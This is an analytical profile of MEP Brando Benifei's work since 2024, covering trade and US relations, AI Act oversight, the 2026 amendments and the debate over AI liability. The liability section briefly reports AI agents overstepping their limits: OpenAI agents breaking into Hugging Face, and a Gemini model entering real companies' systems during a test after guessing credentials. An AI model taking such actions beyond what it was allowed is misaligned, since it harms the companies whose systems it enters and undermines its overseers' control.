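Their roles are easier to separate on facial recognition. Benifei supported a ban first and wanted it to go further. Tudorache changed his mind later, but that probably mattered more to the outcome in the Parliament, because his group's votes helped turn a left-wing demand into a majority position. He also spoke for the pair on the broad definition of AI when they presented the draft, and argued against exempting general-purpose systems.

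Other people also contributed a lot to the rules for general-purpose models. The shadow rapporteurs helped develop the Parliament's 2023 position and defend it against the three governments. According to Agence Europe, the provisional agreement resembled a compromise the Commission had proposed. Benifei can take credit for continuing to support binding rules publicly while his own country's government opposed them, but the evidence does not show that he designed the two-level system.

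In March 2024 Benifei and Tudorache shared the "MEP of the Mandate" award from *The Parliament Magazine*, a commercial publication independent of the Parliament. Benifei's later biographies often leave out that he shared it. He also left this out that spring, when he wrote in the end-of-term report from Eurodeputati PD that the magazine had honoured him as MEP of the parliamentary term, particularly for his work on AI.

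## What has he done since his re-election in 2024?

### The 2024 election

Benifei won a third term in June 2024 with 64,831 preference votes, according to Wikipedia's *North-West Italy (European Parliament constituency)*. The International Institute of Communications' profile, *Brando Benifei MEP*, rounds this to 65,000. The European Parliament's official results confirm that he won a seat, but they list only the winners' names, so they can't be used to check the exact total.

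The PD again won five seats in the North-West. LegnanoNews (2024) listed the winners as Cecilia Strada, Giorgio Gori, Alessandro Zan, Irene Tinagli and Benifei. Strada, who headed the list, received 284,785 preference votes, more than four times as many as Benifei.

His seat was safer than in 2019, though. Zan had also won in the North-East and gave up his North-West seat, which went to the next candidate, Pierfrancesco Maran. Benifei would therefore have kept his seat even if Maran had finished ahead of him.

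Benifei was the only Ligurian among the constituency's 20 winners, according to BizJournal Liguria's *Elezioni europee, dei liguri passa solo Benifei* (2024). That count excluded Roberto Vannacci, a League candidate who was born in La Spezia only because the army had posted his father there. The article attributed Benifei's success to his experience in Brussels and his visible place on the ballot, directly below Strada.

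### His current offices

Benifei now works mainly on trade and relations with the United States. He is a full member of the Committee on International Trade, and *All committees and subcommittees of the EU Parliament are ready* (Baccini, 2024), dated 19 July 2024, lists him as the S&D group's coordinator there. He became chair of Parliament's US delegation on 30 September.

He is also a full member of the constitutional affairs committee and a substitute on the internal market and legal affairs committees. The S&D Group lists him as a member of the delegation for Brazil and a substitute on both the Euro-Latin American assembly and the delegation for Mercosur, the South American trade bloc.

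The Parliament's website still listed him as chair of the US delegation in November 2026. Members normally keep posts like these until the mid-term reshuffle, due in January 2027, so he should still hold all of his.

He is no longer a full member of the internal market committee, where he led work on the AI Act, so he has no regular vote there. Most of his AI work now comes through a working group and his reputation.

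The trade committee's chair, Bernd Lange, is a German social democrat from Benifei's group, the S&D, which therefore has an unusually strong position on trade. In March 2026, according to European Parliament records, Benifei spoke on cooperation with Canada and on a World Trade Organization conference in Yaoundé. He also submitted a question to the Commission about deaths at work, in which he proposed making social rights and safety a condition for winning public contracts. Labour policy had been his main field ten years earlier.

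### Relations with the United States

Parliamentary delegations maintain relations with parliaments outside the EU, according to Eunews' *EU Parliament, three Italian delegation presidents and five vice presidents* (2024). Parliament's US delegation deals mainly with Congress. The delegation can question officials, receive visitors and travel to Washington, but it can't negotiate trade agreements, which the Commission does for all 27 member states.

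Benifei went to Washington with the delegation in April 2025, the month President Donald Trump announced a 20% tariff on most EU goods and then lowered it to 10% for 90 days. Although Trump was setting the rates, there was good reason to talk to Congress, because the US Constitution gives it the power to set tariffs, and presidents can act alone only under laws that Congress has passed and could change. But few Republicans wanted to challenge Trump, so the visit was more useful for keeping up contacts than for changing policy.

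The dispute led to a deal in July 2025. The United States would charge a 15% tariff on most EU goods, while the EU would abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. The EU's tariff cuts required legislation that the Parliament could veto, and as trade coordinator, Benifei had a direct part in how it used that power.

In January 2026, while Trump was pressing his claim to Greenland, Benifei called for the Parliament to freeze its vote on the trade deal. Trump then threatened new tariffs on eight European countries that had opposed him over the island. The trade committee suspended its work on the deal on 21 January, and Trump withdrew the threat the same day.

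The freeze deserves little credit for that, since Trump had also been talking to NATO's secretary general and financial markets had fallen sharply. Benifei's group also could not have stopped the vote alone. Manfred Weber, who leads the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group, had also said that approval was impossible for the time being.

The committee resumed its work in February after the January freeze, but soon paused again when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. In March the Parliament backed the EU's tariff cuts under the deal, with conditions that included an end date.

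Democrats won back both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament calls for renewed US ties after election ‘rebuke to Trump’* (2026), which gave Benifei a more promising counterpart in Congress. "American voters want to turn the page on Trump's agenda," he said the day after the vote. He cited the cost of living, restrictions on civil rights and the conduct of the immigration authorities, and urged Congress to take back powers from the executive.

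He also set out what he wanted from the new Congress:

- a gradual return to zero tariffs
- stronger support for Ukraine
- efforts to resolve the crisis in the Middle East
- cooperation on semiconductors and critical raw materials
- action against unfair competition in global markets

Zero tariffs will be the hardest to get. Trump can veto a bill that limits his tariff powers, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. Benifei's statement was strikingly partisan for the head of a delegation that has to work with both parties. Lange was more guarded, writing in *US-Midterms* the day before the vote that Europe had to be prepared for all scenarios.

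The delegation discussed the results on 9 November, according to the European Parliament. A month earlier, Benifei had joined the chairs of the foreign affairs, human rights, trade and legal affairs bodies in a joint statement. Such statements are not binding, but they carry more weight than one from the delegation alone because some of those committees handle legislation.

### The AI working group

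Benifei has kept a formal role in AI policy as co-chair of the Parliament's working group on the AI Act, which first met on 24 October 2024. According to the Parliament's *Working Group* page, the coordinators of the internal market and civil liberties committees set up the group to monitor how the Commission and national governments implement and enforce the law.

Benifei co-chairs the European Parliament's AI oversight group for the internal market committee, although he is only a substitute member of that committee. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew Europe group, co-chairs it for the civil liberties committee. Kroet (2024) reported in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* that members of the legal affairs committee also take part.

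The group can ask questions and publicise problems, but it can't change the Act or fine a company. It first concentrated on the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the AI Office was organising. Benifei had worried about this arrangement in 2023, when he opposed leaving key decisions to that office. The Parliament has no vote on the code, so the working group was its main chance to influence the details.

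MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that members asked for a list of the people helping to draft the code and wanted to send comments to its chairs. Benifei told MLex that mistakes at this early stage might be "disastrous". On 12 December 2024 he reported to the internal market committee on the first draft and said some measures needed to be clearer and stronger, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*.

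On 27 January 2025 he returned to the committee with a broader complaint. Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources* reported that the Parliament's monitors had found too little transparency and too few resources in the implementation of the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. Resources matter a great deal because the AI Office has to assess models whose developers know far more about them than it does.

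The final code came out in July 2025. Benifei and McNamara called it a compromise that provided a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. At the time, it was unclear whether the largest developers would sign the voluntary code.

The working group was still meeting on 4 March 2026, when Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gave it a speech on enforcement, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*. The Act also makes his office responsible for policing the AI systems that those institutions use.

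The group's record up to then consisted of hearings, requests for information and public comments. That is reasonable for a monitoring body, but it makes the group's influence hard to measure. If the AI Office strengthened a draft, the reason could be Benifei's criticism or similar criticism from researchers and campaigners.

### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act before most of its rules for high-risk systems had taken effect. Benifei did not lead the Parliament's work this time. The rapporteurs were McNamara, for the civil liberties committee, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, for the internal market committee, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). McNamara was also responsible, with Benifei, for monitoring the Act's implementation.

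The main change gave developers of high-risk systems more time to comply. The deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and exam scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

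The best argument for delay was that the technical standards for complying with the law were late, and several governments had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce it. Without standards, a small company would have had to work out for itself, for example, what counted as adequate human oversight, and might have had to redo the work later.

Kokalari also made a broader argument about competitiveness. In a debate that October, she said Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape the world's rules for it (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). This is a weaker case for delay, since the high-risk rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe.

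Benifei himself had reported the lack of resources ten months before the Commission made its proposal. But a staff shortage can justify a bigger budget just as well as a later deadline. The delay also means that people whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan have to wait longer for the Act's protections, which the practical argument tends to leave out.

Besides moving dates, the amendments took machinery and its AI safety components out of the high-risk rules that apply directly, as Ståhl and Romani (2026) explained in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery law. Ståhl and Romani, both trade union officials, gave the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. If nobody has required the manufacturer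 to keep the right records, the driver may be unable to show that the system was at fault.

### Liability for AI

The AI Act mostly leaves it to other laws to decide who pays when AI causes harm, as in the forklift example. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant legal duty, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this failure had caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

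Benifei argued for new liability rules in an October 2026 interview with Ramsha Jahangir for Tech Policy Press, an American publication. He said that the AI Act has no general system of civil liability and that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed. Soares, who summarised the interview, added that the directive's withdrawal had left victims with the problem of proving fault and causation, particularly when an AI system makes its own decisions.

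Several recent incidents had made the problem more concrete. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported similar incidents.

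According to Jahangir's programme *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The AI Office had gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, said in the same programme that the Commission had started sending companies requests for information about three weeks later. By mid-October, Euronews was describing the incidents as the law's first enforcement test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

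But Virkkunen was talking mainly about whether regulators could make companies reduce risks, and Benifei about what happens to victims when companies don't. Even perfect enforcement of the AI Act would not compensate Hugging Face for the cost of a break-in.

Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, addressed compensation more directly in a parliamentary debate on 22 October. He said the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments had been very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He also pointed to the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers some of the same issues.

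That is a serious reply, at least for consumers. The revised directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so nobody had yet been able to test it in court. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company whose systems an agent has hacked would have to rely on national law, which varies between countries. The directive is also poorly suited to harm caused by a model that its developer is still testing and has not put on the market.

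These gaps support Benifei's case for new rules, but not for simply reviving the 2022 proposal, which still required victims to show that somebody was at fault. If a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its agent does something nobody expected, there may be no fault to prove. A law for that situation would need strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless. The objection is that strict liability could discourage companies from running the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour.

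Benifei had allies in the October debate. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the S&D group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covered testing and development. Kokalari replied that the Greens and Socialists were "living on a completely different planet" and that the EU already had a full rulebook.

The division was mostly, but not entirely, between left and right. Axel Voss, from Kokalari's own group, proposed mandatory testing, liability requirements and international inspections modelled on those for nuclear energy. Earlier that month, the constitutional affairs committee, of which Benifei is a full member, had also backed an international AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation. A majority for new liability rules would probably need many more EPP members to side with Voss. Even with a majority,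 the Parliament could only ask the Commission to propose a law.

### The warning of December 2026

By then the Socialists' relations with the EPP were worsening. Von der Leyen's Commission relies on an informal alliance of the EPP, the S&D and Renew Europe, which Italian newspapers call the "Ursula majority". At the start of the term the three groups had 401 of the Parliament's 720 seats. But the EPP had enough seats to pass laws with the groups to its right, and has sometimes done so. On 25 November 2026 the S&D and Renew suspended coalition talks with the EPP after it again voted with the far right, according to Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026).

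A week later, on 2 December, Benifei warned that the majority might be nearing its end and called on the EPP to stop working with the right. He told Cuomo (2026, *Benifei*) that the Socialists would stay in the alliance as long as there was real cooperation, and that they would discuss their future position at an internal day of reflection on 8 December.

Benifei does not lead the S&D group, so the decision is not his alone. The threat is also risky. If the Socialists left, von der Leyen would lose a large block of dependable votes, but the EPP would have more reason to turn to the right. The Socialists could then lose much of their influence over the laws they are trying to protect, including the AI Act.

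On 4 December il Giornale's *Accordo per salvare l'alleanza Ue* (2026) reported a deal to save the alliance, under which the Commission would consult the centrist groups before proposing new laws. This would give the Socialists an earlier say, which could help Benifei on a subject like liability, where progress depends on the Commission making a proposal. But his complaint was about how the EPP votes in the Parliament, and the Commission's promise to consult the groups can't bind the EPP's members.
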